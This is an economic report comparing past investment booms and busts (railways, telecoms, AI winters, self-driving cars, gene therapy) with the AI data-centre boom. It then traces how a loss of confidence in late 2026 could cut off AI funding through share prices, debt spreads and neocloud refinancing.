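At the peak in 1847, railways accounted for half of all investment in Britain. Nearly all of the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. A buyer might pay a £1 deposit on a £20 share and owe the remaining £19, which the company could demand in "calls" as construction went on. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that such shares amplified gains much as borrowing does. If a line's better prospects added £1 to the value of each share, the buyer's £1 stake became worth £2.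 Small deposits also let promoters launch many railways at once, but the later calls pushed share prices down.

British railway share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64% by October 1849. But construction spending more than tripled in the two years after the peak, because companies needed about a year to start building after Parliament's approval and shareholders still owed instalments on their shares. Companies also finished half-built lines, reasoning that a small return was better than none. Investment then fell every year from 1848 to 1852, by 78% in all, a drop that would count as a halt if it happened to AI spending. In 1850 Parliament approved only eight miles of new line.

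The cause was commercial. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took about half of revenue instead of the expected 40%, and revenue was 30–40% below forecast. Even the official forecasts had put profits at only about 7% of capital. Suppose a line was expected to cost £100,000 and take in £11,667 a year, leaving £7,000 after running costs. With errors of this size, it would have cost £150,000, taken in about £7,600 a year and kept about £3,800, a return of 2.5%, which was less than government bonds paid.

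A severe financial panic in the autumn of 1847 had little effect on railway spending. Railway shares reached their lowest point only in 1849, when companies slashed dividends and the public learned that George Hudson, the best-known railway promoter, had falsified accounts.

Historians disagree about whether investors should have foreseen their losses. Odlyzko argues that they could have done so by the middle of 1846. A widely read survey by the science writer Dionysius Lardner, published that October, implied that there would be too little traffic for so many lines. Most critics at the time worried about where the money for construction would come from, and assumed that finished lines would be profitable. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell 2012) finds the investors more reasonable. They forecast short-term dividends correctly and, allowing for those forecasts, priced railways much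 like other companies, but they misjudged the longer term. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner 2012) also rejects the popular picture of the investors as naive amateurs.

Railway investors in the 1840s also had a good reason to be patient. In the railway mania of the 1830s, share prices collapsed early, but the lines eventually earned shareholders more than government bonds did. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) describes it as apparently the only gigantic investment mania that succeeded. People who remembered it could easily mistake the falling prices after 1845 for another temporary setback. AI investors who held on through the doubts of 2024 have had a similar experience.

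Debt played a secondary role. Railway companies borrowed at high rates and issued preference shares, whose holders receive dividends first. Lenders and preference shareholders nearly always did well, while ordinary shareholders bore the losses. The crash did little damage to the banks, Odlyzko told Transformer. American railroads relied much more on bonds, and when investors stopped buying them in 1873, the resulting failures brought down one of New York's biggest banks, according to EconoFact.

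Companies ran trains on nearly every line they had completed, and revenue covered the running costs. Investment rose again in the 1860s, when Britain had another railway mania. Odlyzko estimates that real investment in that mania was about as large as in the 1840s, though smaller relative to the economy.

### US telecoms from 1996 to 2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened US telephone markets to new competitors just as internet use was taking off. Capital spending by listed telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or from about 0.6% to 1.2% of US output. *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006) reports that employment in the industry grew 36% between January 1996 and March 2001. AI investment is larger. Moody's expects six companies to spend $800 billion in 2026, which is about 2.5% of US output, although some of that money goes to other countries.

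The telecommunications industry believed internet traffic was growing tenfold each year, when it was doubling. Over four years, tenfold annual growth would multiply traffic by 10,000, while doubling multiplies it by 16. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) also describes the industry's forecasts as highly inaccurate, though it traces both the boom and the bust to changes in technology and regulation.

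Technical progress made the glut worse. Engineers had learned to send many colours of light through a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. By 2002, companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre. In Barbarino and Jovanovic's model of the industry, companies can learn the size of the market only by building. But real companies could have checked the traffic figures, and Odlyzko noticed the error at the time.

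Telecoms shares began to fall in 2000, and new carriers that had never made a profit could no longer sell enough shares or bonds to complete their networks. The boom had relied heavily on debt, which carriers owed to bond buyers, banks and their own suppliers. Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion of credit by 2000. One of them, the carrier Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Nvidia has taken on a similar risk. The Business Times reports that it is guaranteeing up to $105 billion of leases on a data-centre campus that will house its chips for OpenAI.

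Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to billions of dollars of false accounting. By 2003, US telecoms companies were investing roughly half as much as in 2000.

Railway spending kept rising for two years after share prices fell because shareholders were legally bound to pay calls, the instalments still due on their shares. Lenders could refuse further loans to struggling telecoms companies, so telecoms spending turned down soon after share prices did. AI companies' long leases and purchase contracts could keep construction going as the calls did, but only if the companies can still raise the money to honour them.

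The networks remained in use after their original owners failed. In 2002, two Asian companies agreed to buy 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, although its network had cost more than $10 billion to build. Later owners used the cheap capacity for broadband and online video, and investment partly recovered from the mid-2000s. Most of the cost of a cable goes into digging and laying ducts, which last for decades. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist quoted by Transformer, doubts that AI data centres will hold their value as well as cable networks, because their chips are inefficient at most other tasks and many of the sites are far from users.

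### The AI winters

Governments paid for most early AI research, and they withdrew money from it several times.

In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a machine translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and used six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought practical translation might be three to five years away. US defence, intelligence and science agencies wanted to read Soviet publications, and they spent about $20 million (roughly $200 million in today's money) on machine translation over the next decade.

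The agencies then asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the results. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs. In 1966 the committee reported that human translators were faster, more accurate and cheaper than machines, and that there was no shortage of them. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the machine's output, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than a human translation. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

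US agencies then stopped nearly all their funding for machine translation, though some money remained for practical systems. The US Air Force began using one called Systran in 1970, and the European Commission bought it in 1976. In the early 1990s, the US military's research agency, DARPA, started a new machine translation research programme.

Britain's cuts came after a report by James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, commissioned the report and published it in 1973. Lighthill divided AI into automation for practical tasks, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between the two, which was largely work on general-purpose robots. He supported the first two but saw little value in the bridge. *NLP Meets the World* (Shomir Wilson, 2025) quotes his statement that discoveries in AI had nowhere "produced the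 major impact that was then promised".

Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot has ten options at each step, a plan of ten steps can take 10 billion different forms, so a method that works in a toy world fails in a realistic one. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied that the field had scientific aims of its own that Lighthill's three categories left out. The council sided with Lighthill and cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities. The government resumed support in 1983, mainly because Japan had announced a large programme of its own. The British plan, the Alvey programme, was a £350 million advanced computing programme shared with industry.

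The collapse of the late 1980s involved a commercial product, the expert system, which applies hundreds or thousands of if–then rules that programmers have collected from specialists. One called XCON chose the parts for customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Other companies bought expert systems, many of which ran on expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp. In 1983, DARPA announced a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on advanced computing, including a self-driving vehicle.

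Many expert systems disappointed their buyers. They were costly to maintain because each new rule could conflict with old ones, and they gave absurd answers to questions outside their narrow subjects. In 1987, the market for Lisp machines collapsed because cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same software. That year Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, began making deep cuts to its AI projects.

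The computer scientist James Hendler, whose account Wilson summarises, gives three causes for this winter. US agencies had cut research funding in the 1970s, but the cuts took five to ten years to have their full effect because projects already approved ran their course. AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were successful in industry, in favour of topics where they had made less progress. Cheap hardware also disrupted the way research was organised. If Hendler is right, the technical failings of expert systems were only part of the cause. Cheaper hardware also reduced demand for Lisp machines, much as investors feared in 2025 that DeepSeek would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

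AI funding recovered gradually during the 1990s and grew fast after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

### Self-driving cars

In 2016, Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride service by 2021. The following year, it promised $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI, and Volkswagen later contributed cash and assets worth $2.6 billion. Argo tested its cars in several cities but did not build a profitable service. In October 2022, after Argo had failed to attract new investors, the two carmakers closed it, though no accident had forced them to. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". Ford then moved its money to driver-assistance systems, which it could sell sooner.

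Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors (GM), told investors in 2021 that it could reach $50 billion in yearly revenue by 2030. Its trouble began with an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because Cruise had not properly told officials about the dragging.

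GM kept funding Cruise at a lower level for another year. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, it gave up on robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money still needed. The accident and the loss of regulators' trust had delayed Cruise's revenue, but GM might have waited longer if it had expected Cruise to win the market.

Much of the competition came from Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded slowly to other cities. It raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, two months before GM gave up, and $16 billion in February 2026, when it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had funded the work for more than a decade before outside investors put in large sums.

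Safety fears and missed deadlines ended two of the best-funded self-driving car developers, while a third, Waymo, attracted more money than ever. By the time Cruise failed, investors could see from Waymo's service that the technology worked.

### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually with a modified virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending about $200 million a year on it by the mid-1990s, and biotechnology companies were investing too. In 1995, an NIH panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky concluded that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients and that researchers had oversold their results. The panel recommended more basic research on the viruses and the diseases. Researchers kept starting new trials.

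Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, joined one of these trials at the University of Pennsylvania. He died of an extreme immune reaction on 17 September 1999, four days after an injection of the virus. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules. Gelsinger's blood ammonia had been too high for him to take part, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died in earlier experiments.

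In January 2000, the FDA stopped all trials at the university's gene therapy institute. The NIH then found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events in trials using the same type of virus. In March, the two agencies introduced closer monitoring of trials.

Gene therapy suffered another setback in 2002. French doctors had used it to repair the immune systems of infants who would otherwise probably have died young, but two of the children developed leukaemia because the virus used to deliver the new gene had inserted it next to a gene that can cause cancer. The FDA temporarily stopped 27 related trials in January 2003.

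It is hard to tell how much investment Gelsinger's death drove away, because biotechnology shares rose for six months after it and then crashed with other technology shares in March 2000. New trials dipped over the next few years, but the NIH continued to fund research. Scientists developed safer viruses, some discovered by the leader of the trial in which Gelsinger died. European regulators approved a gene therapy for the first time in 2012, and in 2017 the FDA approved one for an inherited form of blindness. By 2020, companies working on gene and cell therapies were raising about $20 billion a year.

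### The cases compared

The table separates the three AI winters because different sponsors withdrew in each.

| Case | Who paid | What they expected | What failed first | How fast money left | When it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Private individuals | Profits of 10% a year | Returns on finished lines | Spending rose for two years after shares peaked, then fell 78% in five | 1860s |
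| US telecoms | Shareholders, bond buyers, banks, equipment makers | Traffic growing tenfold a year | Demand, then funding for unprofitable carriers | Spending roughly halved in three years | Partly, from the mid-2000s |
| Machine translation | US defence, intelligence and science agencies | Practical translation in about five years | Quality and cost compared with human translators | Within a few years of the 1966 report | Early 1990s for large US research programmes |
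| British AI research | Science Research Council | Progress towards general-purpose robots | Methods that worked only on toy problems | Soon after the 1973 report | 1983 |
| Expert systems | Companies and DARPA | Specialist advice from software | Upkeep of the rules and sales of Lisp machines | Within a few years of 1987 | Gradually from the 1990s |
| Self-driving cars | Carmakers, Alphabet, private investors | Robotaxis by about 2020 | Argo's timetable and Cruise's safety | Argo closed at once, Cruise 14 months after its accident | Waymo never lost its funding |
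| Gene therapy | NIH and biotechnology companies | Cures for inherited diseases | Safety and reporting of trials | Funding slowed but never stopped | From about 2012 |

### Whether technical disappointment was enough

Machine translation is the clearest case of technical disappointment ending funding. The agencies withdrew because the machines translated badly, not because of a financial crisis or scandal. But ALPAC compared machines with human translators on cost as well as quality. If the machines had translated just as badly for a hundredth of the price, the agencies might have kept some of them for rough work.

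British AI research is nearly as clear a case, since the council acted on one expert's view that the methods would not scale up. Argo also closed because of slow technical progress, though it might have survived if another investor had agreed to wait. The other cases have mixed causes. Customers abandoned Lisp machines partly because cheaper alternatives had arrived, and Cruise might have recovered from its accident if it had been open with regulators or had faced less competition.

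AI developers now sell tens of billions of dollars of services a year, whereas machine translation, British AI research and Argo had almost no revenue from customers. Sponsors of those three efforts were paying only for a future result and had no reason to continue once they stopped expecting it. Expert systems did have customers, and Digital Equipment Corporation went on using XCON after the market for Lisp machines had collapsed. A technical disappointment could destroy the case for larger AI models and still leave the income from existing services in place. None of the five cases shows technical disappointment alone stopping an industry with sales as large as AI's.

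### Whether money leaves faster when few sponsors supply it

Some of the fastest exits involved very few sponsors. Two carmakers closed Argo with a single announcement, and one council could shrink most of British AI research. By contrast, railway companies, with thousands of shareholders, kept building for years after investors began to lose confidence.

A field is more likely to lose all its funding when the money comes from few sponsors. Suppose each sponsor has a 20% chance of leaving in a bad year. A field with one sponsor then has a 20% chance of losing all its money. A field with ten equal sponsors who decide independently loses the same share of its funding on average, but its chance of losing everything is about one in 10 million. That difference mostly disappears if all ten respond to the same bad news, as the telecoms industry's lenders did.

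But a single sponsor can also be unusually patient. Alphabet supported Waymo for more than a decade without asking other investors to agree, and GM funded Cruise for over a year after its accident. The NIH kept paying for gene therapy research after Gelsinger's death. Hendler's account of the 1980s describes a similar delay, with government cuts taking years to reach projects that agencies had already approved.

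Differences in what the money was buying also confound the comparison. A research sponsor can stop paying salaries within months and lose little of lasting value, but a railway company with a half-built bridge had good reason to finish it. Telecoms had many lenders and still lost money faster than the railways did. The evidence supports the narrower claim that concentrated funding leaves the outcome to a few people, who may stop suddenly or continue long after a wider market would have given up.

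AI combines both patterns. A few hyperscalers have supplied much of the money from their own businesses, so investment would change a lot if one board changed its mind. They can also keep investing, as Alphabet did with Waymo, as long as they don't need outsiders' money.

### Whether anyone blamed a lack of theory

None of these sponsors cited the lack of a theory as a reason for stopping. In several cases, experts who noticed the gap recommended more research to fill it. ALPAC wanted the government to support linguistics as a science, without judging it by its immediate usefulness for translation. Orkin and Motulsky's panel gave similar advice about the biology behind gene therapy.

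Lighthill came closest to giving a theoretical reason for ending a boom. He argued from the combinatorial explosion that existing methods would fail on larger problems, and his argument helped to end their funding. This was almost the opposite of a complaint about missing theory, because he had some theory of the methods' limits.

Gaps in knowledge still contributed to these failures. The researchers running Jesse Gelsinger's gene therapy trial could not predict how strongly his immune system would react. A better understanding of language might also have led machine translation researchers to promise less in 1954. But sponsors responded to the failures themselves, whatever the underlying cause, and investors in AI would probably do the same.

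### How far the comparison can be trusted

Five cases are too few to estimate how often technical trouble stops funding, and people remember these five because something dramatic happened. They are less likely to remember technologies that disappointed for decades but kept their sponsors. Governments have funded research on fusion power since the 1950s, for example, although no fusion plant sells electricity. Adding fusion to the table would weaken the claim that technical disappointment ends funding, but adding the many small projects that sponsors quietly dropped would strengthen it.

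The sponsors' stated reasons are also imperfect evidence. An agency that already wanted to save money could use a critical report to justify the cut, and a carmaker has reason to blame the market when its engineers could not finish a project.

Today's funding structure has no exact precedent either. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, places AI in a series of booms from canals and railways to dot-com companies, but also models some newer features. Companies compete for a few dominant positions and finance the race with debt and stakes in one another. In the model's cautious baseline, they invest about 50% more than would be best for society. When a boom fails, indebted companies have to sell specialised chips at a loss, and one company's failure can spread to others that own part of it or have lent to it. These results are estimates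 of what could happen, from a model fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals.

The way hyperscalers fund themselves is also changing quickly. The Business Times reports that they issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. Waymo would have been a fair guide in 2024 to how patiently they might fund AI, but by 2026 they depended much more on bond buyers, who can stop lending, as they did with the telecoms companies.

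## By what steps would a loss of confidence cut off funding?

A loss of confidence would reach AI developers mainly through the companies that borrow to build data centres for them. Investors who expected less revenue from AI would first pay less for AI shares, and lenders would then charge more for loans. Some neoclouds would be unable to replace their old loans with new ones. They would build fewer data centres and buy fewer chips, and chipmakers that had guaranteed their debts would lose money as well as orders. In the sell-off of October to December 2026, share prices fell and weak borrowers had to pay far more for debt, but the largest companies kept building.

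### Lower expected revenue and falling share prices

Share prices can fall long before anyone cancels an order. On 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, shares in the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 6% and SoftBank's fell as much as 10%, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Bad news about one developer quickly lowers other companies' share prices because many suppliers depend on the same few customers.

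High valuations make share prices more sensitive to a loss of confidence. When Anthropic's shares fell to $82.78 on 24 November, the company was still worth about 40 times its previous 12 months' sales, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Most of that value depends on sales Anthropic has yet to make, so a small change in expected growth can move the price a lot.

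The hyperscalers' income from advertising, online shops and ordinary cloud services limits the damage, because it doesn't depend on what investors think of AI. A lower share price mainly hurts companies that still need to raise money.

### More expensive debt

Most of the planned construction depends on borrowing. JPMorgan expects cash flow and share sales to cover only about a quarter of the $5.5 trillion of AI spending, according to the German market report *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. Lenders watch share prices because shareholders absorb losses first. When a company's shares fall, its lenders have less protection, and it can raise less by selling new shares to repay its loans.

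A bond pays fixed interest, so a buyer who pays less for it earns a higher yield. On 1 December, a CoreWeave bond that pays $9.75 a year and returns $100 in 2031 cost $78.98 and so yielded 16.17%. An Amazon bond due the same year yielded 5.47%. A bond's spread is the gap between its yield and that of a safe benchmark, such as a government bond. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* analysed 110 bonds and found that their spreads changed very unevenly in the three months to early December.

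| Borrower | Median rise in spread |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 percentage points |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 percentage points |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 percentage points |
| Oracle | 1.78 percentage points |
| CoreWeave, bonds not secured on any assets | 5.57 percentage points |

The spread on a project's bonds rises less when its tenant is financially strong. It rose by 0.61 points for a data centre leased to Amazon, compared with 2.90 points for one leased to CoreWeave.

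Trouble at a customer that several companies share spreads to their lenders as well as their shareholders. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for the separate companies that had borrowed to build Meta's data centres in Louisiana and Texas (Schmedders, 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*). An investor who had bought both companies' bonds to spread the risk still depended on Meta for both. Schmedders, a finance professor, argues that even without a default, the prices of all these investments could fall together if Meta cut its spending plans.

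Lenders can also reach a limit on how much they want to lend to AI. A finance lawyer told Reuters in November that debt investors had full books and were asking whether they had lent as much to AI as they wanted to that year. A bank in that position may turn down a loan it considers sound. There is a similar limit in Zeira's model, where prices crash once no new investors are left to enter the market.

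Fixed interest rates slow this step. CoreWeave pays the same interest on its existing bonds however far their price falls, and higher yields raise its borrowing costs only when it borrows again. A company's exposure therefore depends on how soon its debts fall due and how much construction it still has to finance.

### Neoclouds that cannot refinance

CoreWeave will have to borrow again soon. It owed $47.5 billion at the end of September, and nearly $11 billion of that falls due in 2027, according to *הימורים על פשיטת רגל* (2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Its third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier, but its operating profit of $207 million did not cover its net interest expense of $846 million.

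If CoreWeave replaced the $11 billion with new unsecured bonds, the interest would be about $1.1 billion a year at 9.675%, the yield on bonds it issued in June, and $1.9 billion at 17.5%. The extra $0.8–0.9 billion a year is about as much interest as the company now pays in a quarter, which would strain its finances but probably not bankrupt it.

A refusal to lend would be much worse. CoreWeave had $5.7 billion of unused credit, and its operations generated $5.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. Together, these would just about repay the $11 billion, leaving nothing for construction, on which it planned to spend $37–39 billion in 2026 alone. A refusal to lend could therefore force a neocloud to stop building even if it didn't go bankrupt.

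Short-lived collateral makes lenders more nervous. Suppose a company borrows $9 billion against $10 billion of chips and repays the loan evenly over six years. After two years, it still owes $6 billion. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, they are then worth $6 billion, which covers the loan. If they lose their value evenly over three years, they are worth only $3.3 billion, and the lender would lose $2.7 billion if it had to sell them.

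CoreWeave also has commitments that outlast its customers' contracts. It signs data-centre leases of 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter periods, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a blog post that draws on newspaper reports. Schmedders notes that one of its loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract backing it. If AI customers wanted less capacity when their contracts ended, CoreWeave would still owe the remaining rent and loan payments.

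Signed contracts help sustain funding when confidence falls. In early December, banks offered investors a $4.3 billion CoreWeave loan secured on chips that Meta had contracted to use. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reports interest at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark, although CoreWeave's unsecured bonds then yielded about 16.7%. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, and the company cut the margin to about 3 points.

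CoreWeave plans to avoid unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027 and expects loans of this kind to cover more than 90% of the associated spending. That strategy works only for capacity that a creditworthy customer has already agreed to rent. It may also make the unsecured bonds riskier, because the company pledges its best contracts to other lenders.

### Fewer data centres and fewer chip orders

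If neoclouds built less, developers would get computing power later than planned, which could delay training runs and sales. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, told The Straits Times that a slowdown in data-centre construction could slow Anthropic's development and reduce its future revenue, and therefore its value. Lower expected revenue would make lenders even more cautious.

A builder can also lose its customer if a project is delayed. The neocloud Nscale has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, which Anthropic can leave if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, compared with nearly 500,000 planned. Losing the contract would make it even harder for Nscale to borrow for the rest.

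Several builders signed contracts well before they had the money to fulfil them. SB Energy, which is majority-owned by SoftBank, has not yet completed a data centre and needs $174 billion to deliver on contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI. Nebius, another neocloud, has raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion its planned sites require, according to its chief executive.

Projects that are already half built slow the decline. Suppose a company has spent $6 billion on a data centre expected to cost $10 billion when the centre's expected value on completion falls to $7 billion. The company still has reason to finish, because the remaining $4 billion gets it an asset worth $7 billion, but it would cancel a similar project on which it had spent nothing. British railway companies finished half-built lines in the 1840s for the same reason, but they could demand the money from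 their shareholders, whereas a neocloud must find a lender for the last $4 billion.

Chipmakers could lose sales sooner than builders do. A company might complete a building that will last 20 years but delay buying chips that will be outdated in five. Hyperscalers might replace some of the lost orders, since they have other income and could take over sites cheaply from failed neoclouds. But they would have less reason to buy new chips if they could also buy the neoclouds' used ones.

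Leases can protect lenders even if the tenant leaves. Meta's leases in Louisiana can run until 2049, but it has the option to leave every four years. If it leaves and the buildings sell for less than an agreed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference. The project has about $27 billion of debt and only $1.12 of cash available for each $1 of payments due, so lenders depend heavily on Meta's promise to cover a shortfall.

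### Suppliers that finance their customers

In circular finance, a supplier invests in its customers, lends to them or guarantees their debts, and they use the money to buy its products. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. It also guarantees leases for OpenAI's data centres. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, has promised to cover Anthropic's leases of chips and equipment if necessary. Perhaps for that reason, Broadcom's bonds have the highest median spread, 1.23 percentage points, of the five large chipmakers Reuters examined.

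These arrangements can increase a supplier's losses. In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker sells a neocloud $10 billion of chips, buys $1 billion of its shares and guarantees the loan that pays for the chips. Two years later, the neocloud fails while still owing $5 billion on the loan, and the used chips sell for $2 billion. The chipmaker pays lenders the remaining $3 billion, loses its $1 billion stake and misses out on a second order that would have brought $6 billion in profit. In total, it is $10 billion worse off than if the neocloud had survived.

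High profit margins give a chipmaker some protection. The chipmaker in the example earned $6 billion on the first sale and lost $4 billion directly, so it still came out ahead. With a margin of 20%, it would have earned only $2 billion and lost money overall. Lucent suffered such losses when the telecoms companies it had financed failed.

Guarantees slow the loss of funding as long as lenders trust the guarantor. A neocloud with a weak balance sheet can keep borrowing because a much stronger company will repay the debt if the neocloud can't. But one guarantor backs many projects, so doubts about it affect all of them at once. Sources told Reuters in early November that some lenders were reluctant to finance new deals even with backing from companies such as Anthropic and Google.

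### When prospects have not changed

A project can lose its funding even if it is as likely to succeed as before. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, call this danger "financing risk". A young company that needs money in several stages depends on investors who have not yet committed. An investor who doubts that others will fund the next stage may refuse to fund this one, and if all investors reason this way, their doubts prove correct.

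In their model, a company needs the same amount of money in each round. It may fail, find a buyer or need another round. Investors see a public signal of whether the funding market is good or bad, and the current state tends to persist. The signal contains no information about the company's technology.

The following case uses one set of numbers from the paper. Each round costs $100 million and gives the company a 50% chance of finding a buyer, a 20% chance of failing and a 30% chance of needing more money. A buyer pays $300 million if other investors are willing to fund the company, but only $100 million if they are not, because the company then has no alternative. The market has an 80% chance of being in the same state next year, and investors require a 10% return.

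| What investors expect | Value of investing now |
|---|---|
| Funding continues in good and bad markets | $50 million gain |
| Funding stops in bad markets, and the market is good now | $23 million gain |
| Funding stops in bad markets, and the market is bad now | $35 million loss |

In the bad market, the average price a buyer would pay is 0.2 × $300 million + 0.8 × $100 million = $140 million. The company has a 50% chance of getting it, which is worth about $64 million today. The chance of reaching another round in a better market adds about $1 million. The total of about $65 million is far less than the $100 million cost, so a rational investor refuses. Yet the chance of technical failure is 20% in every row of the table, and if every investor expected the others to continue, they would all be right to invest.

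Fear about the next round stops funding only if the company's weak position also lowers what it can earn now. If a buyer always paid $300 million, a single round would be worth about $136 million and cost $100 million. An investor would fund it even if nobody planned to fund another, so the expectation that funding would stop would be wrong. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf focus mainly on the sale price, but they mention that employees might also leave and customers might delay purchases.

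A richer investor with enough money for two rounds would not solve the problem, because if the market were bad when the second round came, they would expect the same loss as anyone else and keep the money. Without a binding promise, only an investor who could pay for every future round from the income on their capital would be safe. At a 10% return, funding rounds of $10 billion a year would require $100 billion in capital.

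Investors can instead commit the money in advance, but they lose the chance to stop if the project goes badly. In the example, promising two rounds raises the project's value by about $16 million if investors can withdraw the money after a technical failure. If they can't, the expected waste is about $18 million, which is more than the promise adds.

### Why training runs are exposed

Financing risk is greatest for projects that are expensive, likely to fail and hard to judge along the way. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant, whose owner can raise all the money at the start because the technology is familiar, with a new kind of biofuel plant that needs a pilot and a demonstration first. A data centre leased to Amazon is like the coal plant, while a series of ever larger training runs is more like the biofuel plant, because investors want to see how good each model is before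 they pay for the next.

A contract that releases money only if a model is good enough is also hard to write. A model may pass its benchmarks but sell badly, or sell well only until rivals catch up. Investors therefore prefer to decide at each stage whether to keep funding the developer, which leaves it dependent on the market at that moment. Larger training runs increase this dependence because fewer investors can pay for one alone.

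The model describes start-ups without income, so it overstates the risk to companies with large revenues. Hyperscalers are the least exposed, although negative cash flow in 2026 has made them more dependent on outside funding. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports OpenAI's claim that it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Anthropic had a similar amount before its listing, so either company could probably fund a large training run through a bad year.

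Money raised by selling shares is also committed, because shareholders can sell to one another but cannot demand their money back from the company. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predict that in a bad market fewer risky companies will get funding, but those that do will raise enough to avoid needing more soon. In autumn 2026, Anthropic raised a record amount while SB Energy put its planned listing on hold. This only weakly supports their model, because investors who preferred a company with real revenue would have made the same choice.

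### The sell-off of October to December 2026

Lenders had recently been enthusiastic. In June, the data-centre company Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a site used by CoreWeave, down from 10% seven months earlier (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

AI debt issuance shrank before share prices fell in the autumn. Parekh reports that global issuance dropped 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. US technology shares still reached a record in late September, so the steps don't always happen in order. However, monthly totals depend on the timing of a few huge deals, and companies still issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in the year to early December.

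By mid-October, CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and its shares had fallen by almost a quarter in a week. On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100 index of large Nasdaq-listed companies entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak. Four days later, Reuters reported that banks that had been eager to fund AI projects a few weeks earlier were now reluctant.

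Anthropic listed in the middle of this. Investors had asked for seven times as many shares as were available, and more than half of the institutions that bid got none, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and ended the day at $97.17. Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that they closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the offer price of $83, after falling as low as $75.61.

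Anthropic kept the money it had raised, so the fall in its share price did not reduce its ability to train models, but it could make the next share sale harder for both Anthropic and OpenAI. However, an early fall is a poor guide to a company's future. Facebook's shares dropped below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012. In addition, Anthropic's employees could sell some of their shares from the first day, which would lower the price regardless of what investors thought of AI.

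On 25 November, the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds rose to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default, reached records for CoreWeave, Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX. A rough formula turns that price into a probability:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly price of insurance / (1 − share of the debt recovered)

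Around the start of December, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about 11.67% of the insured amount each year. If lenders recover 40% after a default, that price implies a 19% chance of default each year, or about two in three over five years. Sellers also charge for taking the risk, so they probably expect a default to be less likely than that. The price of insuring Alphabet's debt reached a record, but this meant only that a default had become slightly more likely, and it remained improbable.

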